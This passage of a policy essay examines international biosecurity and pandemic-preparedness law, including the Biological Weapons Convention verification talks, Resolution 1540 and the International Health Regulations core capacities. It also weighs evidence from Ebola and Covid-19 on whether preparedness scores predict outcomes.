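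Any stronger measures would have to come from the further working group on compliance and verification that the draft proposes. Its agenda would include mandatory declarations and on-site checks. Delegates broadly agree that the group should exist, but they have argued over whether its mandate should mention "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase that all parties accepted in 2022. CBW Events reports that during the February 2026 session some objected to the word "possible" because, they argued, a verification system must be legally binding to be effective. Others replied that voluntary measures could usefully supplement a core of binding ones. In August the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding".

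The scope of verification may matter even more for preparedness. In February the United States proposed that the group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include cooperation under Article X, and others pointed to further prohibitions elsewhere in the treaty. Under the American proposal, verification would cover what states must not do, but no one would assess whether they comply with Article IV.

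By the end of August, delegates had settled the section on declarations and almost all of the text on what the verification group would discuss, which used language borrowed from Article I. They had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. However, delegates accept individual paragraphs on the assumption that they will later accept the whole, and if the whole fails, no government is held to any of them. The unsettled text included the fund, the powers of the annual meeting of parties and the role of consensus in the new bodies.

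Consensus has also been hard to reach. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that delegates from 119 countries could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure in December 2025. The meeting ended on the first of its three scheduled days. Iran and Russia have raised the main objections in the Working Group's recent sessions, though the United States also held up several paragraphs in August 2026.

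Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference that set up the talks, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to close on 11 December. In a video message to the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

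Success that week would not change this soon. The report would go to the review conference in 2027. Under the 2025 draft, the verification group would then report to the next review conference, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference earlier. States would still have to ratify any binding agreement that resulted. If that timetable holds, more than thirty years will pass between the rejection of one verification text and the arrival of another.

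### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's trade in nuclear technology became public, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution obliges every UN member to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

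Resolution 1540 goes further than Article IV of the convention. Its list of forbidden acts is specific enough for legislators to copy into a criminal code. States must also account for dangerous materials, protect them physically, police their borders and control exports. These duties apply even to countries outside the convention, such as Israel, and to those that have signed but not ratified it, such as Egypt. But the resolution is directed at terrorists and traffickers, so it adds little against a government's own weapons programme.

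Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt "appropriate effective" laws. Outsiders could assess whether a law is effective, since one that no one enforces plainly is not, but the word "appropriate" leaves part of the decision to the state. A government with few laboratories can reasonably claim that light controls are appropriate for it, and the resolution does not specify how light they may be. The Security Council called for a first report from each state within six months but set no date by which the laws had to be in force.

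A committee of all the Council's members follows progress with the help of a small group of experts. Over 180 states have sent it at least one report. The experts use these reports and other official information to record each country's measures in a standard table called a matrix. This lets them compare what a government has done with a list of what it should do, which nobody does under the convention. But the Committee says the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance, and it does not publish findings that a state has failed to meet its obligations.

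The resolution sets no penalty for missing or weak laws, though the Council could in theory go further. It adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which also allows it to impose sanctions, and said it would take further decisions if necessary. The resolution invites states to help those that lack the means, so assistance is voluntary, as it is under Article X.

Adopting Resolution 1540 through the Security Council was fast but politically contentious, because fifteen governments had written law for all the others. Several states complained at the time that the Council was acting as a world legislature. This method avoids the need for consensus among the Convention's 189 parties, but it depends on the five permanent members wanting the same thing, as they did in the years after the attacks of September 2001.

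More states have criminal laws on these weapons now than in 2004. Supporters credit the resolution, and the timing fits, but other developments in the same few years could also have led to new laws. In 2001, the Council had ordered all states to act against terrorism. In 2003, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted a plan to get missing national laws passed, and the biological convention's parties spent that year's meetings on national legislation. Ten countries joined the European Union three days after the Council adopted Resolution 1540, and had to apply the EU's export controls as members. Laws that resulted from these developments may appear in the Committee's tables as successes for the resolution.

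The tables can also exaggerate the trend. The Committee began collecting information only in late 2004, so a law from the 1990s may first appear in its records years after that, when an official reports it. A better test would check, for each law, whether the government cited the resolution when it proposed the bill and whether the bill followed a visit by the Committee's experts. It would also check whether countries outside the biological convention, which had no Article IV duty, started passing such laws after 2004. It would be surprising if the resolution had no effect, since it supplied both a legal duty and a checklist, but how much of the rise it caused is much less certain. Passing a law also does not show that anyone inspects laboratories.

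### The case for the Convention

Biological weapons did not spread, although many commentators over the past half-century expected them to become common. Critics who list everything the convention lacks have to account for this. CBW Events calls the outcome an "underlying success" and gives the convention a major part in it. In his December message, Guterres similarly credited the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years.

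After joining the convention, the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It is also unclear how much of the restraint elsewhere was due to the treaty. Germs are hard to aim, slow to act and may infect the attacker's own side, so generals had reasons apart from the treaty to prefer other weapons. The ban probably still mattered, because it made such programmes shameful and obliged governments to hide them, which makes them more expensive and deters scientists who might otherwise take part.

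This argument supports Article I much more than Article IV, because a general's decision against germ warfare does not secure the pathogens held in laboratories. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory had sent them, though a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The United States had made biological weapons a crime in 1990 to implement the convention. But Congress did not require every laboratory holding the most dangerous pathogens to register, or the people handling them to pass security checks, until after the letters. Article IV had arguably called for such measures since 1975, though it did not name them.

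## The International Health Regulations and their core capacities

The International Health Regulations list many of the abilities that the Biological Weapons Convention leaves each government to work out for itself. The World Health Assembly, which includes all members of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the first version in 1951. For half a century the rules dealt mainly with ports, airports and the reporting of a few named diseases. Then SARS, a new respiratory infection, spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003. The Assembly rewrote the Regulations in 2005 to cover any health emergency that might spread between countries and to require states to prepare inland as well as at their borders.

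Article 5 of the Regulations requires each state to "develop, strengthen and maintain" the capacity to detect, assess and report outbreaks and other health events, and Article 13 requires the same of the capacity to respond to them. Annex 1 lists the required abilities, known as core capacities. States had to have them "as soon as possible but no later than five years" after the Regulations took effect, which for most states meant by June 2012.

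These articles place the same obligations on poor countries as on rich ones. *The Failure of 'Core Capacities' Under the WHO International Health Regulations* (Bartolini, 2021) contrasts them with the right to health in the UN covenant on economic and social rights, under which states need only take steps towards controlling epidemics over time. Among the main treaties on disease, biological weapons and nuclear safety, the Regulations come closest to a binding minimum standard, because they say that states "shall" develop a list of capacities by a set date. They are much weaker on who judges a state's performance and what happens if it fails.

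### What Annex 1 requires at each level

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) prints the original annex and the changes the Assembly agreed in 2024. The main requirements are as follows.

| Level | Since 2005 | Added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Notice unusual levels of illness or death, report them at once and start basic control measures | Prepare to provide health services in an emergency; involve the community |
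| Intermediate, such as a province | Confirm local reports, support control measures and pass urgent cases upwards | Help local teams with investigations, laboratory tests, supplies and public information |
| National | Assess urgent reports within 48 hours and notify WHO if necessary; provide specialists, laboratory analysis and equipment; keep an emergency plan; operate round the clock | Surveillance; guidance on treatment and infection control; access to health products; dealing with misinformation |
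| Designated airports, ports and land crossings | Medical care for ill travellers, trained inspectors, quarantine arrangements and a contingency plan | Arrangements with laboratories to analyse samples |

Outsiders could check many of these items fairly easily, such as whether a country has a national emergency plan or quarantine arrangements at its main airport. Bartolini classes such items as duties of result. Others are duties of conduct, such as working out quickly which measures will stop an outbreak from spreading.

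The annex sets few numerical requirements. It includes the 48-hour limit, but does not specify how many trained epidemiologists a state needs or how quickly a laboratory must return a result. A state may also send samples to a collaborating centre instead of running every test in its own laboratory. This flexibility makes the standard achievable for a small island, but it also allows two governments with very different systems to claim that they meet it.

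WHO tried to supply the missing detail in non-binding guidance. A checklist issued in 2010 and revised in 2013 even included the number of hazardous specimens a country could refer to a national laboratory each year. Later reporting forms dropped much of this detail, so Bartolini doubts that the checklist can settle whether a state has met the legal minimum.

### The deadlines of 2012, 2014 and 2016

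The Regulations required each state to compare its existing services with the annex by June 2009, and then plan how to fill the gaps by June 2012. A state that reported a "justified need" and submitted a plan could take two more years, and the Regulations did not clearly give anyone the power to refuse. A second extension, to June 2016, was meant for "exceptional circumstances" and required a new plan. WHO's Director-General decided whether to grant it after hearing from a committee of experts.

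That committee's report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015), gives the official count for the 193 states that had joined by June 2007.

| | June 2012 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they met the standard | 42 | 64 |
| Asked for an extension | 118 | 81 |
| Did neither | 33 | 48 |

The figure of 33 comes from subtracting the other two groups from 193. Bartolini counts 38 silent states in 2012, which does not fit WHO's totals.

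More than two years after the original deadline, only a third of states reported that they met the standard. The number that gave WHO no information had risen by almost half. The committee thought this group probably included some states that had built the capacities without reporting it and others that had made little progress.

Many of the states that asked for more time gave serious reasons. One cited three decades of conflict, and another cited a military and political crisis that had disorganized its health system. Others were small islands, or needed the same staff and money for vaccination campaigns and current outbreaks. Most of these states seem to have been unable to comply, though the committee had only their own accounts as evidence.

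The committee met in November 2014, while Ebola was spreading in West Africa. It advised the Director-General to grant every request for a second extension, including those not yet received. The Regulations made a new plan a condition of the extension, but the committee asked the Director-General only to note whether a state had sent one and whether it was adequate, which made the exception available to any state that asked.

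The committee's advice is understandable, because refusing the extension requests would have put 81 states in breach without building any laboratories. But it also showed governments that missing the deadline had no consequences. The committee itself complained that attention had gone to extending deadlines instead of expanding capacities.

When the last extensions ran out in 2016, the Director-General acknowledged that many countries still lacked the capacities, but did not say which. Until then, a state that was behind had to produce a plan to get more time. Bartolini points out that states that still fall short no longer have to produce one.

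### How states grade themselves

Every state must report each year on how it is carrying out the Regulations. From 2010, states did this by answering more than 250 yes-or-no questions. In 2018 WHO replaced these with a shorter form, on which each government rated itself at one of five levels for each of 24 indicators. According to WHO's *Average IHR core capacity SPAR 2nd edition*, the form has covered 15 capacities and 35 indicators since its revision in 2021.

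Bartolini gives the number of returns as 127 in 2016 and 189 in 2018, after the form changed. For 2023 it was 194 out of 196, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). By comparison, only about 60 per cent of parties to the Biological Weapons Convention submit its yearly declarations. The two systems differ in difficulty as well as legal force, since a health ministry can tick boxes about its own services more easily than a foreign ministry can collect facts about military laboratories. Still, the near-universal response suggests that states will carry out a clear yearly duty when it takes little effort.

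The world average for 2024, on WHO's reporting portal, was 64 out of 100.

| WHO region | Average score | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 74 | 2024 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 66 | 2024 |
| South-East Asia | 66 | 2024 |
| Western Pacific | 66 | 2023 |
| Americas | 64 | 2024 |
| Africa | 50 | 2024 |

The gap between WHO's European and African regions is 24 points, and individual countries are further apart. Somalia scored 33, while the average for its region, the Eastern Mediterranean, was 66. Thailand, in the South-East Asia Region, scored 89. For a weakest-link problem, Somalia's score matters more than the regional averages, and a rise in the world score could come entirely from countries that were already strong.

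Scores can also fall. *Progress on International Health Regulations core capacities in the Western Pacific Region* found that the region's average rose from 68 per cent in 2021 to 72 in 2022, then dropped to 66 in 2023. The Regulations require states to maintain their capacities as well as build them, so a state that once met the standard can later be in breach.

It is hard to tell from these scores how many states comply. Each level is worth 20 points, so a country that rates itself at level three throughout scores 60, but neither the Regulations nor the form specifies a pass mark. Some levels also depend on paperwork. On the 2018 form, for example, a state could reach level three for emergency resources by making an inventory of its health sector's resources. Recent scores also cannot be safely compared with those from before 2018, because the form has changed.

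### What outside experts find

The other main source of scores is the Joint External Evaluation, a visit by foreign and international experts at a government's invitation. It grew from the Global Health Security Agenda, a coalition that the United States launched in 2014, partly in frustration at slow progress on the Regulations. The coalition tested an assessment method in six countries, and WHO adopted its own version in February 2016.

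WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* describes an evaluation of 19 technical areas, with recommendations on what to do first in each. The government first grades itself. A visiting team then reviews the evidence with officials, using about 200 questions, and scores the country on each indicator. Madagascar, Namibia and Lesotho received visits in October 2025.

A government that wants to avoid embarrassment can decline to invite a team, withhold approval of the experts chosen, or refuse to let WHO publish the results. Most governments that take part agree to publication. When Bartolini wrote, WHO had carried out 112 missions and published 96 reports.

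Bartolini puts the difference between the two sets of scores at around 20 per cent. Governments tend to rate themselves too highly, and the gap is widest in states that do badly on indexes of civil liberties and the rule of law. The gap had narrowed by the time of his article, perhaps because the simpler form left less room for misunderstanding. But the comparison covers only states that agreed to a visit. Those that refuse may have more to hide, so the true overstatement may be larger.

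An evaluation by outside experts who have visited the laboratory is clearly better evidence of compliance with Annex 1 than a ministry's account of itself, although outside experts can also be wrong. Some countries with high external scores suffered badly from Covid-19, which raises the separate question of whether the scores measure what matters in an epidemic.

The committee of 2014 had recommended combining self-assessment with peer review and voluntary external evaluation. In 2020 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel set up by WHO and the World Bank, called for regular external reviews of every state. States have resisted such a requirement. The Assembly toned down the references to external review when it adopted a five-year preparedness plan in 2018, and the 2024 amendments did not make external review compulsory.

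### Why so many states missed the standard

The 2005 Regulations created no fund to pay for the capacities they required. Bartolini cites World Bank estimates that the necessary investment worldwide is $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. That is very little compared with the cost of a pandemic, but the countries with the most left to build are often the least able to pay.

Richer states took on only a weak duty to help. Under Article 44, states "shall undertake to collaborate with each other, to the extent possible", including by raising money for developing countries. Poor governments had to build their capacities by a fixed date, but the richer governments that could have made this achievable could give nothing and say they had no money to spare.

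In 2014 the United States was funding preparedness work in 30 countries, and the G7 promised to support 76, but it did not monitor whether its members kept that promise. WHO must assist states that request it, yet nearly 80 per cent of its budget comes from voluntary contributions, many of which donors restrict to specific purposes. In *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, Ramakrishnan (2026) notes an oversight committee's concern that WHO's emergency workforce has shrunk by 23 per cent.

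Some critics object to how the duty distributes costs. Legge (2025), in *Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities*, argues that a low-income country's investment in core capacities mainly benefits people elsewhere. The same money might save more of the country's own people if spent on safe childbirth, childhood vaccination or clean water. Legge accepts that states should be accountable for duties they have agreed to, but sees a colonial pattern in rich countries pressing poor ones to protect the rest of the world while keeping vaccines for themselves.

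Legge gives no figures for how the benefits are divided, and he probably understates what a country gains at home. A surveillance system that can spot a new virus can also spot cholera or measles, and the 2014 committee considered the capacities useful to the country that builds them. But a government that has good reason to spend its next million dollars on midwives is unlikely to build laboratories unless other countries pay for them.

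Money was part of the problem, but the committee also found that many national focal points had too little authority or capacity. Other ministries often assumed the Regulations concerned only the health ministry, although an outbreak may begin on a farm or arrive through an airport. A focal point could not fix this alone, much as contact points under the Biological Weapons Convention often cannot make other ministries give them information.

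States also suffered no penalty for missing the standard. WHO publishes the self-assessments but does not then hold a critical hearing on each country. The Regulations allow arbitration between states only if both accept it, and no state had formally invoked the dispute procedure when Bartolini wrote. He also found no consequence for a late, incomplete or missing report, and WHO's rules contain no established system of sanctions for breaches of the Regulations.

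States miss even simple, precise duties under the Regulations. A government must give an initial reply within 24 hours when WHO asks it to verify a reported outbreak. According to Ramakrishnan, WHO sent 255 such requests in 2025 and received timely replies to only 61 per cent. The Regulations also require states to confirm their focal points' contact details every year. In 2023, WHO recorded updates from only half of the focal points, though some of the others may have had nothing to change.

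### The amendments of 2024

A revised version of the Regulations came into force on 19 September 2025. It expands Annex 1 and is also meant to remedy some of these weaknesses. Every state must now have a National IHR Authority, which "shall coordinate the implementation" of the Regulations within its jurisdiction. This role is broader than that of the focal point, which passes messages to and from WHO, and it addresses the complaint that nobody in government was in charge. However, a state may still give both jobs to the same office, and the text does not specify what power the authority must have over other ministries.

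The new financing provisions have softer wording. One sentence requires states to "maintain or increase domestic funding", but only "as necessary" and "subject to applicable law and available resources". It also provides for international help "as appropriate". A finance minister could cite any of these phrases to justify cutting the preparedness budget.

The amendments also create a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to analyse what countries need, identify possible sources of money, help governments apply for it and encourage voluntary contributions. This could help a country that cannot work out how to use the various funds, but no state has to pay a fixed share into the mechanism. At the 2026 Assembly, many countries were still calling for more international financial assistance.

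A new committee of all the parties will oversee this work, meeting at least once every two years. The Regulations make it "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and require it to act in a non-punitive way. This may encourage a struggling government to be frank about its problems, but it does little about a government that could comply and chooses not to.

The amended articles set no separate deadline for the new capacities. The deadline is still five years after the Regulations took effect for each state, which means 2012 for nearly all of them. Read literally, the articles made duties such as preparing to counter misinformation overdue on the day they became law. In practice, governments will have to decide for themselves how quickly to act.

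### Opting out

An amendment to the Regulations binds every party that does not reject it within ten months of WHO's formal notice, and it takes effect two months after that deadline. Until the Assembly changed the procedure in 2022, states had eighteen months to object. A late rejection has no effect. A state that rejects an amendment in time remains bound by the earlier text, so rejecting the 2024 changes did not release any state from the original core capacities.

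A state can also accept an amendment with a reservation that excludes part of it, if the reservation is compatible with the purpose of the Regulations. If at least a third of the other parties object and the state does not withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can reject it by majority vote. A state that needs more time to change its laws can declare this and take up to another year.

According to Ramakrishnan, eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments and two made reservations. WHO's *International Health Regulations* lists 182 of 196 parties under the new text, although eleven rejections would leave 185. The difference is most likely because Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 change in procedure, so the old, longer periods applied to them and they had until March 2026 to object to the 2024 amendments.

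The opt-out rule helps a treaty that needs nearly every state to take part. Silence counts as consent, so inattentive or overburdened governments end up inside the system. The rule also keeps a few states from delaying the rest. The states with the weakest services did not leave in this case, although that is the usual worry. According to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO's results in Africa* (2026), 47 countries in the region with the lowest average score adopted the amendments. Rejections by wealthy states such as the United States and Italy matter more for the money that poorer countries hoped to receive.

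Almost universal acceptance is easier to achieve when a breach carries no penalty. If missing a deadline had meant losing trade or aid, more governments would probably have tried to opt out. The figure of 182 therefore shows that the procedure gets states to join, but it is little evidence of how many would accept a standard with real penalties for failure.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 the Assembly also adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that covers pandemic prevention, health systems, research and access to vaccines. Unlike the Regulations, it will bind only states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

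The agreement requires its parties to plan for pandemics, improve surveillance, strengthen their health systems and look after their health workers. It often uses "shall", but it qualifies these duties according to national circumstances, domestic law and available resources. The qualifiers based on a country's resources are fairer to poor states than the unqualified requirement in Annex 1, but they make a breach harder to establish.

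The agreement does not replace the core capacities with a more exact standard or set a new deadline for meeting them. Parties are to strengthen their surveillance in line with the Regulations, and the two instruments are to share the Coordinating Financial Mechanism. The agreement expressly gives WHO's secretariat no power to dictate national laws or policies. For a government that already falls short of Annex 1, it adds political attention and perhaps better access to money, but little that an inspector could measure.

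The most contested part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement is an annex on sharing pathogens. Countries would promptly share samples and genetic data from pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and in return would get fairer access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. This would give countries with weak health services a direct reason to find and report dangerous viruses, which the 2005 Regulations largely failed to do.

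Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2026. WHO (2026) described adopting the annex as critical for opening the agreement for signature, so the whole treaty is on hold. After another round of talks in November, reported in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments were aiming for May 2027. Even if they meet that date, 60 states will still have to ratify the agreement before any of its preparedness duties become binding.

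## What Ebola and Covid-19 showed about preparedness standards

A binding duty to build the core capacities makes sense only if one country's weakness endangers others and the listed capacities are the ones that limit epidemics. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 is a good test of the first assumption, and Covid-19 let researchers test the second on nearly every country at once.

### How Ebola spread from Guinea

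The Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013 with a small child in Meliandou, a village in south-eastern Guinea. Following the International Health Regulations' provisions for local reporting, the village health post told district officials on 24 January 2014 about five patients who had died quickly after severe diarrhoea. Investigators suspected cholera. Guinea relied on foreign laboratories to test for Ebola, and French scientists did not identify the virus until 21 March, about three months after the first case. By then the virus had reached the capital, Conakry.

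Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had only one or two doctors for every 100,000 people, and Liberia and Sierra Leone were still recovering from civil wars. Many clinics lacked gloves and isolation rooms, so Ebola spread inside them, and about 500 health workers died. Distrust of officials led some families to hide their sick, and in September 2014 villagers in Womey, Guinea, killed eight members of a team that had come to explain the disease.

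Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, cite surveys from Liberia in which people who trusted the government were more likely to follow its advice on Ebola. They credit rebuilding that trust with ending the epidemic. Youth leaders, pastors and imams in Liberia, for example, learned to check households every day for new patients.

| Country | Cases | Deaths |
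|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 14,124 | 3,956 |
| Liberia | 10,678 | 4,810 |
| Guinea | 3,814 | 2,544 |
| Nigeria | 20 | 8 |
| Mali | 8 | 6 |
| United States | 4 | 1 |
| Italy, Senegal, Spain, United Kingdom | 1 each | 0 |

Guinea's poor preparedness did great harm to neighbours that were equally badly prepared, but little to people's health elsewhere. Guinea and two of its neighbours had 99.9 per cent of the Ebola cases, whereas in a strict weakest-link problem every country would have suffered as Guinea did. A country that can isolate patients and trace their contacts can stop Ebola, because people become infectious only once they have symptoms, and they pass the virus on through body fluids.

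The Ebola outbreak was still expensive for other countries. In December 2014 the US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola, some of it for American hospitals. That is more than the World Bank's highest estimate of the annual global cost of the core capacities.

### How Nigeria stopped it

On 20 July 2014 Patrick Sawyer, a Liberian-American official, collapsed at Lagos airport after flying from Liberia. Doctors at a private hospital first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and refused to let him leave. Within three days of his arrival the authorities set up an emergency operations centre, using staff and methods from Nigeria's existing centres for fighting polio.

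Tracing teams found nearly 900 contacts and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms. One contact slipped away to Port Harcourt and started a second cluster there, but the outbreak ended at 20 cases. WHO declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October.

Luck helped, since Sawyer was too ill to go into the city. But Nigeria also had a team that did much the same work every week against another disease, and officials with the authority to redirect it. These mattered most, yet an assessor scoring Nigeria's health service that June would have missed them and probably given it a poor mark.

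Covid-19 tested the weakest-link idea differently, because it emerged in a country that was not especially weak. The Global Health Security Index had ranked China 51st of 195 countries. China's hospitals noticed the new pneumonia within weeks, but in early January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about it. The virus spread through the air, often from people without symptoms, and soon reached almost every country. Raising only the worst-prepared states to a common standard would not have prevented this. Laboratories alone would not have prevented it either if officials were unwilling to pass on what doctors had found.

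### The country that ranked first

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, both American, published the Global Health Security Index with Britain's Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, weeks before the pandemic. They used public information to score each country out of 100 on prevention, detection, response, health care, compliance with international norms and "risk environment", which covers matters such as government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence. *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) explains that the index was partly a response to doubts about WHO's Joint External Evaluation, whose scores were open to bias and hard to compare between countries.

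*Health system resilience and pandemic response* reports that the United States ranked first for preparedness, with a score of 83.5, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9. Two years later the United States had reported more than 700,000 Covid-19 deaths, the most in the world. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) makes a similar comparison between regions. WHO judged from 2018 self-assessments that 86 per cent of European countries were adequately prepared, but only 15 per cent of African ones. Europe then reported 1,294 Covid-19 deaths per million people, and Africa fewer than 205.

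These comparisons are biased against the scores in two ways. First, Covid-19 mainly killed old people, and Africa's population is very young. Second, countries with good surveillance count more of their dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that official figures captured about 75 per cent of Covid-19 deaths in high-income countries and 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

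The United States still did badly, even allowing for both problems. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) ranked it 41st of 57 high-income countries on excess deaths adjusted for age. They blame differing state strategies, early rules that delayed testing and mixed messages to the public. The United States ranked only 30th among the same countries on the index's risk environment category, but its overall score averaged this with excellent marks in other categories.

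The American result shows that a high total score does not guarantee a good response. It is poor evidence that laboratories and emergency plans are useless, because it comes from one country and nobody knows how that country would have fared without them.

### Trust and preparedness scores

Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted estimated infections for conditions such as season, altitude, population density and national income, and deaths per infection for age, obesity and other risks. They then tested about thirty measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time, for an association with the adjusted figures.

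Scores on the Global Health Security Index and the Joint External Evaluation had no meaningful link with infections or with deaths per infection. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low but did well on both outcomes. Trust was a better predictor. If the link is causal, the world would have had 12.9 per cent fewer infections if every country had matched Denmark's trust in government, and 40.3 per cent fewer if every country had matched its level of trust between people.

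That second figure is very large and should be treated with caution. Trusting countries also tend to be more equal and less corrupt, so trust may be a proxy for other advantages. Trust had no significant link with deaths per infection. The conditions in the first step left 60.6 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained.

Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable view of the scores by studying excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, in 183 countries. To adjust for age, they calculated how many people would have died in each country if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate. They then divided the country's actual excess deaths by that number. A country with 2,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 1,000, has a ratio of 2.

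Before the age adjustment, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths, though the link could have been chance, and after it they had clearly fewer. When the team also adjusted for income, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79. But this depended on whose estimates of excess deaths the team used.

| Source of estimates | Change in ratio for 5 more points | 95% interval |
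|---|---|---|
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), Seattle | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| WHO | +0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| *The Economist* | +0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

For countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Most of these countries do not register deaths reliably, so all three sources fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that WHO and *The Economist* may rely too much on official Covid-19 counts. IHME's model may equally overestimate deaths where health systems are weak, which would help create the link. Some members of Ledesma's team also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

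### Why the two results differ

Both teams used IHME's figures for their main results, so the data source does not explain their disagreement, but they measured different outcomes. Preparedness might slightly reduce both infections and the share of patients who die, and the combined effect on total deaths would be easier to detect than either effect alone.

The order of the calculations probably matters as well. Bollyky and colleagues first removed the effect of income from the outcomes, then compared the remainder with each score. Because rich countries tend to score highly, removing the effect of income also removes part of any effect of preparedness. In the simplest version of this method, the second step recovers only 1 − r² of the true effect, where r is the correlation between income and score. If r is 0.7, about half the effect is lost. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this by putting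 income and score into the same calculation. However, Bollyky and colleagues still found a link between trust and infections using the same two steps.

The 2023 result also has statistical weaknesses. Ledesma and colleagues ran 57 tests, so they set a strict significance cut-off of p = 0.0009. After adjustment for income, the overall score has a p-value of 0.0015, which narrowly misses the cut-off, although the interval they report excludes zero. The result for the risk environment easily meets the cut-off.

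The relationship between preparedness scores and outcomes also depends on the period studied. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied reported deaths in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores were associated with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). The link had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55). In the 2024 study of data completeness, which corrected for undercounting, better-prepared countries had an early advantage that then shrank. A 10 per cent higher score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections in the first 100 days after a country's first case, and 9.1 per cent fewer over 300 days. Preparation may help most before less-prepared governments have had time to improvise.

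### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some countries could also shut the virus out. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarizes their December 2025 study, which separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and the other jurisdictions averaged 193. Index scores made no difference on islands, where border controls could provide much of the protection. Elsewhere, after adjustment for income and corruption, a jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. The island results suggest that quarantine can make a country less dependent on weaker states.

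Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided relying on modelled deaths by using only 59 countries with complete monthly records. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but this link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone. They conclude that the index mostly reflects a country's general level of development. With so few countries in each group, they could easily have missed a modest benefit, and their sample leaves out most poor countries.

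Headley and colleagues looked for a benefit outside Covid-19 itself, in routine childhood vaccination across 191 countries. They compared changes before and after 2020, which removes the effect of fixed differences between countries. Countries that scored 57 or more appeared to avoid a fall in coverage of 0.91 percentage points a year. They found the cut-off of 57 by trying successive values until a benefit appeared, which makes a chance result more likely. Of the 22 countries above it, 19 were high-income and none was low-income or lower-middle-income.

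*The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, written for doctors, states that studies have found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes. That claim is now too broad. Capacities probably help, though by an uncertain amount, and probably help more where a government can use them. Ledesma, Boyd and Jang and their colleagues found that the risk environment had the strongest link with deaths of any category. Bollyky and colleagues found no such link for the category as a whole, but their results on trust and corruption also suggest that the risk environment matters.

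### What a minimum standard should measure

These studies compare deaths at home, whereas the Regulations are mainly meant to stop disease from crossing borders. A country could protect its own people well and still be slow to warn its neighbours. The Covid-19 results therefore do not settle whether the core capacities protect other states. Ebola provides better evidence on that question. The crucial measure for Ebola was the time between the first patient and an effective response.

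A standard can directly measure how quickly a country detects and responds to an outbreak. Many health agencies already use a target called 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to start an effective response. Guinea took about three months to detect its Ebola outbreak. The Independent Panel's *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (2025) criticizes existing monitoring of the Regulations for focusing on "static health indicators". A government can satisfy such an indicator by having a laboratory, even if samples sit in a district office for weeks.

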